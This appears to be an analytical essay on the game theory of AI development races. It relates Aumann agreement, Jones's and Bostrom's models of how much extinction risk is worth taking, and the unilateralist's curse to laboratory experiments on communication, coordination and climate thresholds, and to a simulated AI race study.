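### What accurate beliefs would settle

Aumann proved in 1976 that rational people cannot knowingly disagree about a probability if they have a common prior and common knowledge of each other's estimates and rationality. Having a common prior means that they would believe the same thing if they had the same information. They don't need to exchange their evidence. Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson, quoted in Econlib (2015), explain that another person's opinion is already "a powerful summary of everything that person knows".

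Suppose A and B both initially give a planned system a 50 percent chance of being catastrophic. Each privately runs a separate test that gives the right answer 80 percent of the time. A's test indicates danger, which raises A's estimate to 80 percent, while B's test indicates safety, which lowers B's estimate to 20 percent. When they share these estimates, each can infer the other's test result. The two results cancel, so both return to 50 percent. If both had reported 80 percent, both estimates would have risen to 94 percent.

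The common prior is the most doubtful assumption. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, call it problematic and add that it can be hard to make everyone's honest estimates common knowledge. If A initially puts the chance that a system is dangerous at 10 percent and B puts it at 50, and they share evidence that is four times as likely if the system is dangerous as if it is safe, A ends up at 31 percent and B at 80. In the example race game, where the threshold is 40 percent, A would break a joint pause that B would keep, though neither has reasoned badly or hidden anything.

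If both developers know the correct risk figure, that disagreement disappears too. But Aumann's theorem covers only probabilities, so the developers may still want different things.

### Two changes to the example race game

In the example race game, losing to the rival is worth 20. Suppose it is worth −50 instead, so that both developers prefer a catastrophe that ruins everyone to a rival's victory. If the rival races, pausing yields $-50(1-q_1)$, which is negative unless catastrophe is certain. Racing yields $25(1-q_2)$, where 25 is the average of 100 for winning and −50 for losing. Racing is therefore the best reply to a racing rival, however much danger the second racer adds, short of making catastrophe certain. The same is true for any developer that considers defeat at least as bad as catastrophe.

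A joint pause is still an equilibrium once $q_1$ reaches 0.4, but the developers must trust each other more. When the risk is 0.5 whether one developer races or both do, each must believe the other is at least 79 percent likely to pause, up from 67 percent.

If losing is again worth 20 but waiting is worse for the developers, so that a joint pause is worth 30 instead of 60, the joint pause becomes an equilibrium only when $q_1$ reaches 0.7, because racing against a rival that pauses yields $100(1-q_1)$. If $q_2$ is below 0.5, both developers even prefer a joint race to a joint pause. Their race is then not a failure to coordinate, although people who share the danger but not the prize may disagree.

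The table applies both changes to the four cases that introduced the game.

| $q_1$ and $q_2$ | Original values | Losing worth −50 | Joint pause worth 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 and 0.1 | Prisoner's dilemma | Prisoner's dilemma | Both race, and prefer this to a joint pause |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | Assurance game | Assurance game | Both race, and are no worse off than in a joint pause |
| 0.3 and 0.8 | Chicken | Prisoner's dilemma | Chicken |
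| 0.5 and 0.9 | Both pause | Assurance game | Chicken |

In the last row, the danger was great enough to make pausing the dominant strategy. With either change in values, pausing is no longer dominant, even though the danger is the same.

### How much risk growth is worth

In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the economist Charles Jones (2023) tries to calculate how much risk would be worth taking if there were no rival. He imagines a planner who can use AI to make the economy grow by 10 percent a year, but with a 1 percent chance of human extinction each year. Americans today value a year of life at about six times a year's consumption. This ratio rises as people get richer, because further consumption matters less to them and staying alive matters more. The planner should switch the AI off when the ratio reaches ten, which is the growth rate divided by the annual risk of extinction.

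How soon the planner stops using the AI depends on risk aversion, $\gamma$, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses its value. At $\gamma=1$, every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of welfare, and the planner runs the AI for 40 years, which multiplies consumption by 55 and carries a one in three chance of extinction. The planner stops after 4.5 years at $\gamma=2$, accepting a total extinction risk of 4 percent, and after 2.4 years at $\gamma=3$, accepting 2 percent. The decision also depends heavily on the estimated danger, because none of these planners uses the AI at all if the risk is 2 percent a year.

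In a second model, the risk comes all at once when the planner adopts the AI. Without AI, consumption grows by 2 percent a year and 1 percent of people die each year. Jones finds the largest chance of extinction worth accepting:

| Risk aversion $\gamma$ | 10% growth | Infinite consumption | 10% growth, half the death rate | Infinite consumption, half the death rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93.4% | 57.2% | 95.1% |
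| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29.0% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

Infinite consumption is worth so little at $\gamma=2$ because a year of life today already has a value of 6, and no amount of wealth can raise that above 7. A jump to infinite wealth could therefore justify at most a one in seven chance of extinction. Jones's figure is half of that because ordinary growth would bring part of the gain anyway. The model puts no such ceiling on the value of longer life, because a lower death rate and a lower chance of extinction both make people less likely to die.

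Two planners who agree that the risk is 10 percent can therefore reach opposite decisions. At $\gamma=2$, a planner who expects only wealth should refuse, and one who also expects AI to halve the death rate should accept. The second planner's hope is partly a belief about medicine, so their disagreement is not entirely about values. However, no finding about AI would show which $\gamma$ is right.

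Houlden (2024) extends *The AI Dilemma* and finds that the case for taking large risks weakens if the economy can also grow without AI. Jones's model also implies that poor people should be more willing than rich people to take these risks, because extra consumption is worth more to them. By that reasoning, the heads of AI companies should be unusually cautious, unless they want something other than consumption.

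### Whose lives count

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) focuses on longer life as the benefit and compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that would otherwise be fatal. He assumes that people alive now have 40 years left on average, and that medicine devised by a superintelligence would keep their death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, giving them a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. If launching superintelligence kills everyone with probability $x$, it raises life expectancy whenever $(1-x) \times 1400$ exceeds 40, which is true for any risk below 97 percent. If superintelligence added only 20 years, the limit would be 33 percent.

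Those limits apply to a choice between launching now and never launching. Waiting can be better if safety research is making progress. In the tables in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the best delay is about eight months when the risk starts at 20 percent and falls by a tenth each year. Waiting a year would then reduce the risk by about two percentage points. But about one person in 40 would die during that year, and four in five of them would have survived an immediate launch, so about 2 percent of people would die because of the wait, which roughly cancels the gain. When the risk starts at 50 percent, the best delay is over nine years, because a year of research removes more risk and fewer of the people who die during the wait would have survived an immediate launch.

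People who care less about distant years would also wait longer. With a discount rate of 3 percent a year, the eight-month wait becomes 2.6 years, and if safety research makes no progress, a 50 percent risk is enough to rule out launching at all. In many of Bostrom's more detailed scenarios, the best plan is to move quickly until AGI exists and then pause briefly before deploying it, because researchers would learn most from studying the real system.

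If 1,400 years of life is worth 100 on the scale of the example race game, never launching would be worth about 3, and a permanent joint pause would hold only if the risk were at least 0.97. This is a reason to want superintelligence soon, but not necessarily to build it first. If the winner shared the cure for ageing, losing would be worth almost as much as winning, so a developer with these values would gain little by overtaking a careful rival.

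Bostrom counts only people who already exist, and most of his critics start with that choice. In the replies to the forum copy, one reader pointed out that existing people also want their children to be happy and the world not to end. Another argued that earlier generations, reasoning the same way, would have risked everything for a slim chance of immortality. Bostrom answered that he would not endorse this standpoint all things considered, but thought it might be one component of a more plausible view. The mathematician Olle Häggström is not satisfied with that kind of answer, and says in *Full speed ahead!* that Bostrom must take responsibility for what he chose to publish first. He also objects that the analysis never mentions consent, and thinks at least a solid majority of the world's population should agree before anyone takes such a gamble.

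Giving later generations more weight can make a planner accept either less risk or more. In Jones's model with infinite consumption and $\gamma=2$, a planner who hardly discounts the future tolerates a 3.1 percent risk of extinction, compared with 7.1 percent for one who discounts it more, because extinction would destroy more of what the first planner values. But if AI also halves the death rate, the first planner tolerates 91 percent and the second 30, because future generations would live longer too. *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, rejects all such reasoning about the far future, arguing that nobody can predict consequences that far ahead well enough to justify heavy sacrifices now.

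Leaders might take risks that are bad for humanity even if a catastrophe would kill them too. A person who will die within a few decades anyway has much less to lose than humanity as a whole, and *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* concludes that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept riskier gambles than would be rational for humanity. If superintelligence would add 20 years to anyone's life, then by Bostrom's formula someone with 10 years left gains from a launch at any risk below 67 percent, while the limit for someone with 70 years left is 22 percent. Bostrom says that the old, the sick and the poor should, other things being equal, prefer an earlier launch. Leaders who feared only for their companies could ignore even their own deaths, as the labs in Gan's model do.

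### The most risk-tolerant capable actor

When any one of several actors can impose a risk on everybody, the most extreme attitude among them matters more than the average. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg call a version of this problem the unilateralist's curse. Several agents all want what is best for everyone, and any of them can take an action whose true value is unknown. Each estimates the value with some random error and acts if the estimate is positive. A harmful action will therefore be taken if even one agent overestimates its value by enough. Their examples include Thomas Austin, a landowner who released a dozen or two European rabbits in Australia in 1859, expecting little harm. Many others could have done the same but had not.

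If each of $N$ agents independently has a probability $p$ of wrongly judging the action to be good, the chance that at least one acts is $1-(1-p)^N$. Suppose the action's true value is −1 and the agents' errors in estimating it are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1. The chance that at least one acts is then 16 percent with one agent, about 50 percent with four and 82 percent with ten.

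In this form, the problem comes entirely from errors of judgment. If the agents pooled their information and arrived at the same estimate, the bias towards acting would disappear, so developers that all knew the true risk would not have it. Bostrom and colleagues show that agents could also correct for the bias without talking, by each asking what the action is probably worth given that everyone else has decided against it. In one of their examples, this means acting only if the estimate is above 0.54 when there are two agents, and above 1 when there are four.

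If actors agree on the risk but differ in their values, one of them may still decide to take it, and sharing information doesn't help. Suppose ten developers agree on the risk, and each independently has a 10 percent chance of finding it worth taking. The chance that at least one does is about 65 percent, and that developer has made no mistake by its own standards.

The others may then race too. Suppose the risk in the example race game is 0.6 whether one developer races or both do, and a joint pause is worth 60 to A but only 30 to B. Each gets 40 by racing alone, 24 in a joint race and 8 by pausing alone. B does better by racing whatever A does, and A, which would pause only if B did, races too. Both end up with 24, although both prefer the joint pause. A could offer B a little more than 10 to pause and still have nearly 50, but only if A could rely on B to keep the deal.

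Bostrom and colleagues suggest that agents should submit to a majority vote even if they privately disagree with the result. That works for people who share an aim and differ only in their judgment. People with a different aim have less reason to accept the result, and the paper includes an example of five nations, one of which intends to go ahead regardless of the vote.

B sets the pace only because it can build the system. If only a few actors can, it is less likely that one of them will be exceptionally tolerant of risk. But those few may be the ones who favored building it from the start. Bostrom and colleagues note that agents who thought an action was a bad idea may have stopped developing the ability to carry it out.

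### Telling belief from value

In public, leaders seldom separate how likely they think a catastrophe is from how they would weigh it against losing. Trump and his allies dismiss the warnings, so they differ from the company heads at least partly in belief. Trump's statements so far don't show what he would want if he accepted Amodei's and Musk's estimates of 10 percent or more. He might agree with those who want to slow down, or he might still mind losing to China more than a one in ten chance of catastrophe.

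Amodei's disagreement with the most pessimistic critics is also largely about how likely catastrophe is. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, a 2026 essay that Haggstrom discusses at length, Amodei says that years of work on AI systems have made him sceptical of tidy theoretical arguments for doom. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, regard doom as almost certain. Such a large difference in belief can matter more than large differences in values. A developer in the example race game that valued a joint pause at only 30 would still keep to it as long as its rival did, if it became as sure of catastrophe as Yudkowsky and Soares are.

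Häggström and Bostrom come much closer to disagreeing only about values. Häggström notes that Bostrom still thinks superintelligence could well cause human extinction. They disagree about whether future generations count and whether anyone may take such a gamble without asking others. Häggström is 58 and fears that AI may kill him before he is 65. By Bostrom's reasoning, someone his age should favor an early launch of superintelligence more than a younger person would, but Häggström calls the proposal abhorrent.

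A stated probability is therefore a poor guide to what a leader would do. Someone who puts the risk at 10 percent and keeps building may value the prize very highly, or may expect rivals to build it anyway. Hassabis's answer in January 2026, that he thought he would support a pause if every competitor joined it, is more useful because it separates those two explanations. If he meant it, he would rather pause with everyone else than keep building alone, whatever he thinks the risk is.

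## Experiments on communication and shared knowledge

Hassabis said he would pause if every competitor paused. Experimental economists call someone like this a conditional cooperator, and such people are common. In *Are People Conditionally Cooperative?* (2001), Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr asked 44 students how much they would put into a shared fund for each amount the others might contribute. Students earned the most by contributing nothing, whatever the others did, but half of them gave more when the others gave more. About a third gave nothing.

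Experiments like this one come close to complete information, although subjects can't know how much the others care about fairness or keeping promises.

### Talk when defecting always pays

If subjects in a prisoner's dilemma cared only about money, they would all defect, and letting them talk first would change nothing. Sally (1995), in *Conversation and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, analysed 35 years of such experiments and found that pure self-interest usually predicts behaviour badly, and predicts the effect of language worst of all. Balliet (2010), in *Communication and Cooperation in Social Dilemmas*, combined 45 estimates of that effect and found that communication raised cooperation by about one standard deviation. If cooperation follows a bell curve, a typical subject who could talk cooperated more than about 84 percent of those who could not. Face-to-face discussion had a larger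 effect (1.21 standard deviations) than written messages (0.46).

*Institutions and Cooperation* (Jin, Spadaro and Balliet, 2024), a newer and far larger review, confirms that talking helps players cooperate. It compared nine features of the rules across six decades of experiments with almost 230,000 participants. Communication and sanctions raised cooperation the most. Cooperation was also higher when the players' interests conflicted less.

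The experiments in *Covenants with and without a Sword* (Ostrom, Walker and Gardner, 1992) may be the closest to an AI race with several developers. They tested communication and sanctions, separately and together. *Common-Pool Resources and Institutions* (Ostrom, 2002) describes the basic game. Eight subjects repeatedly decide how many tokens to invest in a shared resource, such as a fishery, and how many to put in a safe alternative. The group earns most if it invests a total of 36 tokens in the resource. In equilibrium each subject invests 8, for a total of 64, and the group gets only 39 percent of the best possible yield.

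Subjects with 25 tokens each did even worse than that on average, although they came closer to the equilibrium in later rounds. The table gives their average yields under different rules. When sanctions were allowed, subjects saw how much each numbered player had invested and could then pay a fee to fine another player.

| Rules | Share of the best possible yield | After fees and fines |
|---|---|---|
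| No talk and no sanctions | 21% | 21% |
| Sanctions only | 37% | 9% |
| One conversation | 55% | 55% |
| A conversation before every round | 73% | 73% |
| One conversation, with sanctions imposed by the experimenter | 85% | 67% |
| A conversation, with sanctions the group voted for | 93% | 90% |

The experimenters did not enforce agreements made in these conversations, but under the last two sets of rules subjects could fine anyone who broke one. Sanctions without talk left groups worse off than no sanctions, because subjects spent so much on fining each other, sometimes apparently in revenge. The 90 percent in the last row covers only groups that chose to adopt sanctions, and those groups may have been more cooperative to begin with.

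Talk also worked less well when subjects could do more damage. With only 10 tokens each, groups that talked before every round reached 99 percent of the best yield, up from 34 percent without talk. Subjects with 25 tokens broke their agreements more often. Ostrom compares the subjects with 10 tokens to farmers cutting trees with handsaws, and those with 25 to farmers using chainsaws. If AI developers resemble these subjects, a promise that holds while each can gain only a little by cheating may fail once one large training run could decide the race.

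Much of the benefit of talking must come from something other than learning which joint plan is best, judging by two experiments that Ostrom cites. Moir told subjects exactly which joint strategy would earn the group the most. They changed their investments in the next round, then returned to their earlier levels and overused the resource, even though they knew that everyone would gain from restraint. Isaac, McCue and Plott similarly found, in a different game, that telling subjects the best joint strategy did not reduce defection.

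### Why talk works

He, Offerman and van de Ven (2015), in *The Sources of the Communication Gap*, tried to find out what that is. They recruited 334 people in Amsterdam to play a prisoner's dilemma once, in pairs. Two cooperators earned 8 each and two defectors 4 each, while a lone defector earned 12 and left the other with nothing. The pairs played under four conditions:

- Subjects who met only after choosing cooperated 21 percent of the time.
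- Subjects who first spent ten seconds together in silence cooperated only slightly more.
- Subjects who talked for two minutes, but could not say anything that either choice would turn into a lie, cooperated 43 percent of the time.
- Subjects who talked for two minutes without restriction cooperated 77 percent of the time.

Most subjects in the last group promised to cooperate, and most of those kept their word. From cooperation rates and subjects' expectations of their partners, He and colleagues estimate that about three quarters of the 56-point increase came from recognising cooperative partners and the rest from reluctance to break a promise. This division is rough, because a promise also helps the listener judge what kind of person is speaking.

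The two mechanisms change the game in different ways. Suppose a conditional cooperator dislikes exploiting a cooperative partner as much as losing 5. Defecting against a cooperator is then worth 7 instead of 12, less than the 8 from cooperating, but defecting is still the best reply to a defector. For this player, the prisoner's dilemma has become an assurance game, and cooperating makes sense only if the partner is at least 80 percent likely to cooperate. Two minutes of conversation may give the player that much confidence.

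Now suppose a player dislikes breaking a promise as much as losing 5, whatever the partner does. Defecting gains only 4 against either choice, so a player who has promised to cooperate will do so even without trusting the partner. In the example race game with a risk of 0.1, a developer gains 30 by racing if its rival pauses and 36 if its rival races. A leader would therefore keep a promise to pause regardless of the rival only if breaking it felt at least as bad as losing 36, more than a third of the prize.

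Group identity is a third possible mechanism, since people may care more about others once they have met or talked. The evidence is mixed. *The sound of silence in prisoner's dilemma and dictator games* (Bohnet and Frey, 1999) found that seeing each other in silence was enough to make players more generous. He et al. suspect that subjects in that study were partly protecting their reputations. In their own experiment, where even the subjects who chose first knew they would meet their partners afterwards, seeing each other in silence made little difference.

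Hoenow and Pourviseh (2024), in *Intragroup communication in social dilemmas*, tested how talking affects contributions in a social dilemma game with 216 villagers in northern Namibia. Groups that discussed an unrelated topic before hearing about the game contributed more than groups that had not talked. Groups that could discuss the game itself contributed more still. Both kinds of talk mainly raised contributions among people who were not already close. Discussing the game improved the villagers' understanding of it, but this did not explain their higher contributions.

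Talk also did not change what the villagers expected from one another, which seems to conflict with the Amsterdam result. The results may differ because villagers who already know each other learn little about each other's character from a short discussion. Hoenow and Pourviseh suggest that people felt they ought to keep commitments made in the group. Bicchieri (2002) also argues in *Covenants without Swords* that talk works more by activating social norms than by creating a group identity.

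The form of a commitment seems to matter too. Hoenow and Pourviseh describe three earlier experiments in which subjects could state how much they planned to contribute but could not discuss it. Cooperation did not increase in any of them, and in one, contributions fell. A company that only announces that it intends to slow down may therefore influence its rivals much less than the experiments on conversation suggest.

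### Assurance games in the laboratory

Players in an assurance game need no guilt or generosity to cooperate, but they may still fail to do so. The best-known demonstration is by van Huyck, Battalio and Beil (1990), in *Tacit Coordination Games, Strategic Uncertainty, and Coordination Failure*. As Crawford (1991) recounts in *An “Evolutionary” Interpretation of Van Huyck, Battalio, and Beil’s Experimental Results*, groups of 14 to 16 students each chose an effort level from 1 to 7, without talking. A student's payoff in dollars was

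$$0.60 + 0.20 \times (\text{lowest effort in the group}) - 0.10 \times (\text{own effort}).$$

Each student earned \$1.30 if everyone chose 7 and \$0.70 if everyone chose 1. A student who chose 7 when someone else chose 1 earned only \$0.10. Any level was an equilibrium if everyone chose it, and all the students could see that 7 was the best one.

The players' first choices varied widely, and after each round the experimenter announced the lowest one. By the tenth round, 72 percent were choosing the lowest effort. The experimenters then removed the cost of effort for some groups, so that nobody could lose by choosing 7, and by the fifth round 96 percent chose it. When the cost returned, cooperating was risky again, and even near-universal cooperation had not given the same people enough confidence to continue. Within five rounds, 84 percent were at the lowest effort.

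High effort is riskier in larger groups. Suppose the others will choose either 7 or 1. Choosing 7 is then worthwhile only if there is at least an even chance that all of them will choose 7. A single partner must therefore be at least 50 percent likely to choose 7, while each of 15 others deciding independently must be about 95 percent likely to do so. Students who played repeatedly with the same single partner mostly reached the highest effort. Crawford observes that most people seem to think high effort is a good bet in small groups but not in large ones.

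Later researchers have disputed that such failures are typical, since changes in payoffs, feedback and communication can make them much rarer. Cooper, DeJong and colleagues (1992), in *Communication in Coordination Games*, let paired players send non-binding messages. In the game that most resembles an assurance game, one action was less risky and the other could bring both players more. Two-way messages led players to the better equilibrium, but one-way messages often did not. A sender who gets no reply does not know whether the other player believed the message. In another game, which also offered a cooperative action, one-way messages helped, but two-way messages did not always help.

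Aumann objected that a player who intends to be cautious would still promise to cooperate. Charness tested this with Aumann's payoffs. Promises helped greatly when players sent their message before choosing, but when they chose first, the results were not very different from those of players who could send no message. This supports Farrell's view that timing matters, although a purely selfish sender would have had the same reason to lie in both cases. Clark, Kay and Sefton, however, found that agreements were fragile when each player wanted the other to cooperate whatever it planned to do itself. Developers or states promising to pause would also want this of each other.

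### Public and private information

In theory, small errors in each developer's private information can rule out a joint pause that would be possible if both had exactly the same information. Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels tested a version of this prediction in *The Theory of Global Games on Test* (2004). Groups of 15 subjects chose between a safe payment and a risky action that paid more, but only if enough of them took it. How many were needed depended on a value that everyone saw in some sessions. In other sessions, each subject saw a slightly different private estimate of that value.

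Public information moved subjects only slightly closer to the most profitable equilibrium, and subjects with private estimates still coordinated fairly well. Changing the payoffs shifted behaviour in the direction the theory predicts. This is mildly good news for two developers that each put the risk at 0.5, because real people seem not to follow the long chain of doubts that makes a joint pause impossible in theory. The results also suggest that the size of the risk may affect the developers' decisions more than whether they learn it from one public report or two private ones.

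Another experiment found a much clearer advantage for public knowledge. In *The Psychology of Coordination and Common Knowledge* (2014), Thomas, DeScioli, Haque and Pinker asked participants to imagine that they could work alone for a guaranteed profit or try to work with a partner. Working together paid more, but only if the partner made the same choice. Some participants learned of the opportunity privately, some learned from a messenger that the partner had also heard of it, and some heard it over a loudspeaker that both could hear. More participants tried to work together after the loudspeaker announcement than in either of the other cases.

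The two results may differ because the private information left different things uncertain. Heinemann and colleagues' subjects all knew that the others had estimates close to their own. A participant who heard privately about the joint venture could not tell whether the partner had heard of it at all, and that doubt matters much more than a small difference in estimates. An AI developer that does not know whether a rival takes catastrophe seriously is in the same position as the joint-venture participant, and a public statement by the rival could help. Two developers that have published similar estimates of the risk are closer to Heinemann and colleagues' subjects.

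Common knowledge does not always make people do their part. *Common Knowledge, Coordination, and Strategic Mentalizing in Human Social Life* (De Freitas, Thomas et al., 2019) discusses experiments in which someone needs help from at least one volunteer, but each potential helper would rather someone else did it. When everybody knew that everybody knew about the need, people in larger groups were less likely to help. This resembles a game of chicken, and well-informed AI developers in such a game could likewise each keep going, expecting a rival to stop.

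### From students to firms and states

There are few leading AI developers, but whether that helps them cooperate depends on the game. Balliet found that communication made a bigger difference in larger groups, while Jin and colleagues found no consistent effect of group size on cooperation in social dilemmas. The number of players matters most when one defector can ruin the result for everyone, as in the effort game. In the example race game at a risk of 0.5, a developer needs a two in three chance that its rival will pause. If it had five independent rivals, and just one of them racing did as much harm as the single rival does now, each would have to be about 92 percent likely to pause.

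The stakes are the biggest difference between the laboratory and an AI race. Subjects in these experiments typically earned between \$5 and \$35, and losing a round did not kill anyone or put a rival permanently in charge. It is hard to know whether higher stakes would make cooperation more or less likely. A real catastrophe would give conditional cooperators much more to lose from a failure to coordinate, but guilt that outweighs a few euros may not outweigh the chance to dominate an industry or a rival country. Ostrom's subjects with 25 tokens broke more agreements, which is a small sign that temptation matters.

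Her subjects also learned the group's results after every round, so they knew when someone had cheated, and with sanctions they could see who. Developers, by contrast, can hide a training run for months. Even if others detect it, punishment may come too late to matter. *Reward, Punishment, and Cooperation* (Balliet, Mulder and Van Lange, 2011) reviewed 187 estimates and found that punishment raised cooperation by 0.70 standard deviations on average, and by more when the same group kept interacting. Punishment by a central authority was not clearly more effective than punishment by the players themselves. This is encouraging for states, which have no world government to enforce an agreement, provided that a cheater would still need the others afterwards.

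Most of these experiments also had individuals play for themselves, whereas companies and governments decide as groups. *Beyond the Group Mind* (Wildschut, Pinter and colleagues, 2003) reviewed 130 comparisons of individuals and groups in games that mix common and conflicting interests. Groups generally competed more than individuals, which the review attributes to greater fear of the other side and greater greed. If an AI race is a prisoner's dilemma, the cooperation rates of individual students therefore probably overstate how much companies and governments would cooperate.

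Groups may do better than individuals in an assurance game. Feri, Irlenbusch and Sutter (2010), in *Efficiency Gains from Team-Based Coordination*, ran coordination games with 1,101 participants and found that teams of three reached good outcomes much more often than individuals. Discussion inside a team may make it easier to see why cooperation is worth the risk. A cabinet or a company board could have the same advantage, but its members also answer to voters or shareholders, who may blame them more for losing a race than for joining one.

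## Experiments with a known catastrophe and with simulated AI races

Experiments inspired by climate change come closer to the position of informed AI developers than the experiments on communication do. The experimenters tell every subject that the whole group is likely to lose its money unless the members together give up enough of it. In the experiments on communication, subjects could lose money, but no disaster threatened all of them at once.

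### Paying to avoid a shared loss

Milinski, Sommerfeld and colleagues ran the first such experiment, reported in *The collective-risk social dilemma and the prevention of simulated dangerous climate change* (2008). Students played in groups of six, each starting with €40. In each of ten rounds, a student put €0, €2 or €4 into a common fund. If the fund reached €120 by the end, everyone kept the money they had left. If it fell short, they lost that money with a probability that all of them knew from the start.

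An equal share of the target is €20, so members of a successful group keep €20 on average. The table compares this with what each member could expect to keep if nobody paid anything.

| Chance of loss if the group misses the target | Each keeps if all pay an equal share | Each can expect if nobody pays | Groups that reached the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | €20 | €4 | 5 of 10 |
| 50% | €20 | €20 | 1 of 10 |
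| 10% | €20 | €36 | 0 of 10 |

Students who kept their money were acting sensibly when the risk of loss was 10 percent. At 90 percent, the students were in an assurance game. A student who expected the others to give €100 was much better off adding the last €20 than letting the group fail, but would waste the money if the others gave little. Half the groups failed at this level, although every member knew how likely the loss was.

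Those groups narrowly missed the target. This is the worst outcome, because the students pay almost the full amount needed for safety and still face the whole risk. If the danger from AI has a similarly sharp threshold, a slowdown that stops just short of what safety requires could be equally wasteful.

### When nobody knows where the danger begins

The students knew that €120 would keep them safe, but in 2012 Scott Barrett and Astrid Dannenberg published an experiment in which players were unsure about the danger. Uncertainty about how much damage a disaster would do made little difference, and groups still cooperated to avoid it. But when players didn't know exactly where the threshold lay, the game became a prisoner's dilemma again and cooperation collapsed.

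A second experiment by the same pair, published in 2014, measured how much uncertainty it takes to undermine cooperation. *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change* (Hurlstone, White and Newell, 2025) describes the design. Each of ten players had €31 and could buy up to ten chips at €0.10 each and up to ten more at €1 each. Every player received €0.05 for each chip the group bought. If the group bought fewer chips than the threshold, every player lost €15. The players first exchanged proposals and non-binding pledges, then made their purchases once.

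Suppose everyone knows that the threshold is 150 and each player plans to buy 15 chips. A player who leaves out one expensive chip saves €0.95 but loses €15, so nobody wants to fall short. Now suppose the threshold could be anywhere between 100 and 200. One more chip then lowers the chance of disaster by only about one percentage point, which is worth €0.15 to its buyer. Adding the €0.05 return, the chip is worth €0.20 to the buyer and €2 to the group, but it costs €1. Each player gains by not buying it, but all of them are worse off if nobody does.

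A narrower range makes each chip count for more. The middle column is calculated from the payoffs.

| Where the threshold could be | Value of one more chip to its buyer | Groups that avoided disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Exactly 150 | €15.05, if it is the last one needed | 80% |
| 145 to 155 | about €1.55 | 40% |
| 140 to 160 | about €0.80 | 0% |
| 135 to 165 | about €0.55 | 0% |
| 100 to 200 | about €0.20 | 0% |

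An expensive chip costs €1, so a selfish player has a reason to buy one only in the first two rows. No group avoided disaster in any other condition. The same arithmetic explains why uncertainty about the damage matters so little. If the loss could be anything from €10 to €20, a player who left the group one chip short of a known threshold would save less than €1 and still lose at least €10.

It therefore matters a great deal whether developers know where the danger begins, and not only that it exists. If all AI developers knew that any system above a certain level of capability would be fatal, none would gain by building one. In practice, even those who put the chance of catastrophe at 10 percent or more can't say which system would cause it. So each new model may add only a little to the danger, and its developer shares that danger with everyone else while keeping most of the profit.

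The players in these experiments were not purely selfish, though. Hurlstone and colleagues had 240 people play a version of Milinski and colleagues' game, in groups of six with \$40 each. If a group's contributions fell short of the threshold, its players lost 90 percent of whatever they had left. When the threshold could be anywhere from \$0 to \$240, selfish players would be expected to give a total of about \$11 per group. The groups gave \$101 on average, close to the amount that would have been best for the group as a whole.

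Even so, only three of the ten groups in that condition gave \$120, the middle of the range. When the players knew the threshold was exactly \$120, nine of ten groups reached it.

Other groups began with the wide range and received an unexpected warning halfway through. Four of ten groups gave at least \$120 when the warning narrowed the range to between \$84 and \$156, and seven of ten did when it narrowed the range to between \$108 and \$132. The narrower warning clearly raised contributions in the second half, but with so few groups, the improvement from three to seven is not statistically significant. Only two of the ten groups that received the narrower warning gave the \$132, or \$22 per player, that would have made them completely safe.

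A safety test showing that AI models are very close to a specific dangerous ability might work like the narrow warning. An accident showing only that AI is dangerous would be more like the wide warning, because developers still wouldn't know how much further they could safely go.

Uncertainty about the threshold also weakens promises. In earlier threshold experiments that Hurlstone and colleagues review, players who knew the threshold proposed, pledged and paid closely matching amounts. Players who did not know it pledged less than they had proposed and paid less than they had pledged.

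Unequal players must also decide who should pay more. In a 2011 experiment by Tavoni and colleagues, which also used groups of six and a known threshold, the software made three players contribute the maximum for three rounds while the other three contributed nothing, which left the first three poorer. Without communication, the rich players went on giving much less. When players could announce pledges, the rich ones offered to make up the difference, the poor ones trusted them, and groups avoided disaster much more often. AI developers would face a similar question, since the leader and a laggard would lose different amounts from a pause.

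### A simulated AI race

In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) studied a race, which players can win by getting ahead of the others, unlike a threshold game. Their main regressions cover 338 people who were recruited online and matched in pairs. Each person ran a company competing for technological supremacy.

In every round, each player chose between Safe development, which moved their company forward by 1 step, and Unsafe development, which moved it by 1.5. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20 percent chance of ending after the fifth round and each later one. When it ended, the company further ahead won 100 points, worth £2. If the companies were tied, they split the points.

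A company that won or tied could still lose all its earnings to a setback. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the company had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent. Players knew these rules and could see both companies' moves and positions, so ignorance of the danger cannot explain their choices.

Players also got a few points each round. If both chose Safe, they got 1 each, and if both chose Unsafe, they got 2 each. If only one chose Unsafe, that player got 2.4 and the other got 0.6. Game theorists call this a deadlock. As in a prisoner's dilemma, Unsafe scores higher whatever the rival does, but here both players also score higher if both choose Unsafe than if both choose Safe. A single round therefore gives them no reason to cooperate.

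The risk of a setback changes this over a whole race. The table gives the expected earnings, calculated from the paper's formulas, of players who always choose the same action. It also shows how often participants chose Unsafe after the first round.

| Maximum risk | Both always Safe | Both always Unsafe | Unsafe against Safe | Safe against Unsafe | Average share of Unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
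| 10% | 59 | 61.2 | 109.4 | 5.4 | 64% |
| 60% | 59 | 27.2 | 48.6 | 5.4 | 56% |
| 90% | 59 | 6.8 | 12.2 | 5.4 | 56% |

With a maximum risk of 10 percent, the whole race is still a deadlock. At 60 and 90 percent, it would be an assurance game if players had to keep the same action throughout, but they can switch during the race, which makes lasting restraint harder. Suppose the maximum risk is 90 percent, the race lasts nine rounds and the rival always chooses Safe. A player who chooses Unsafe just once wins the entire prize with only a 10 percent chance of a setback. That is worth about 99 points, compared with 59 for always choosing Safe.

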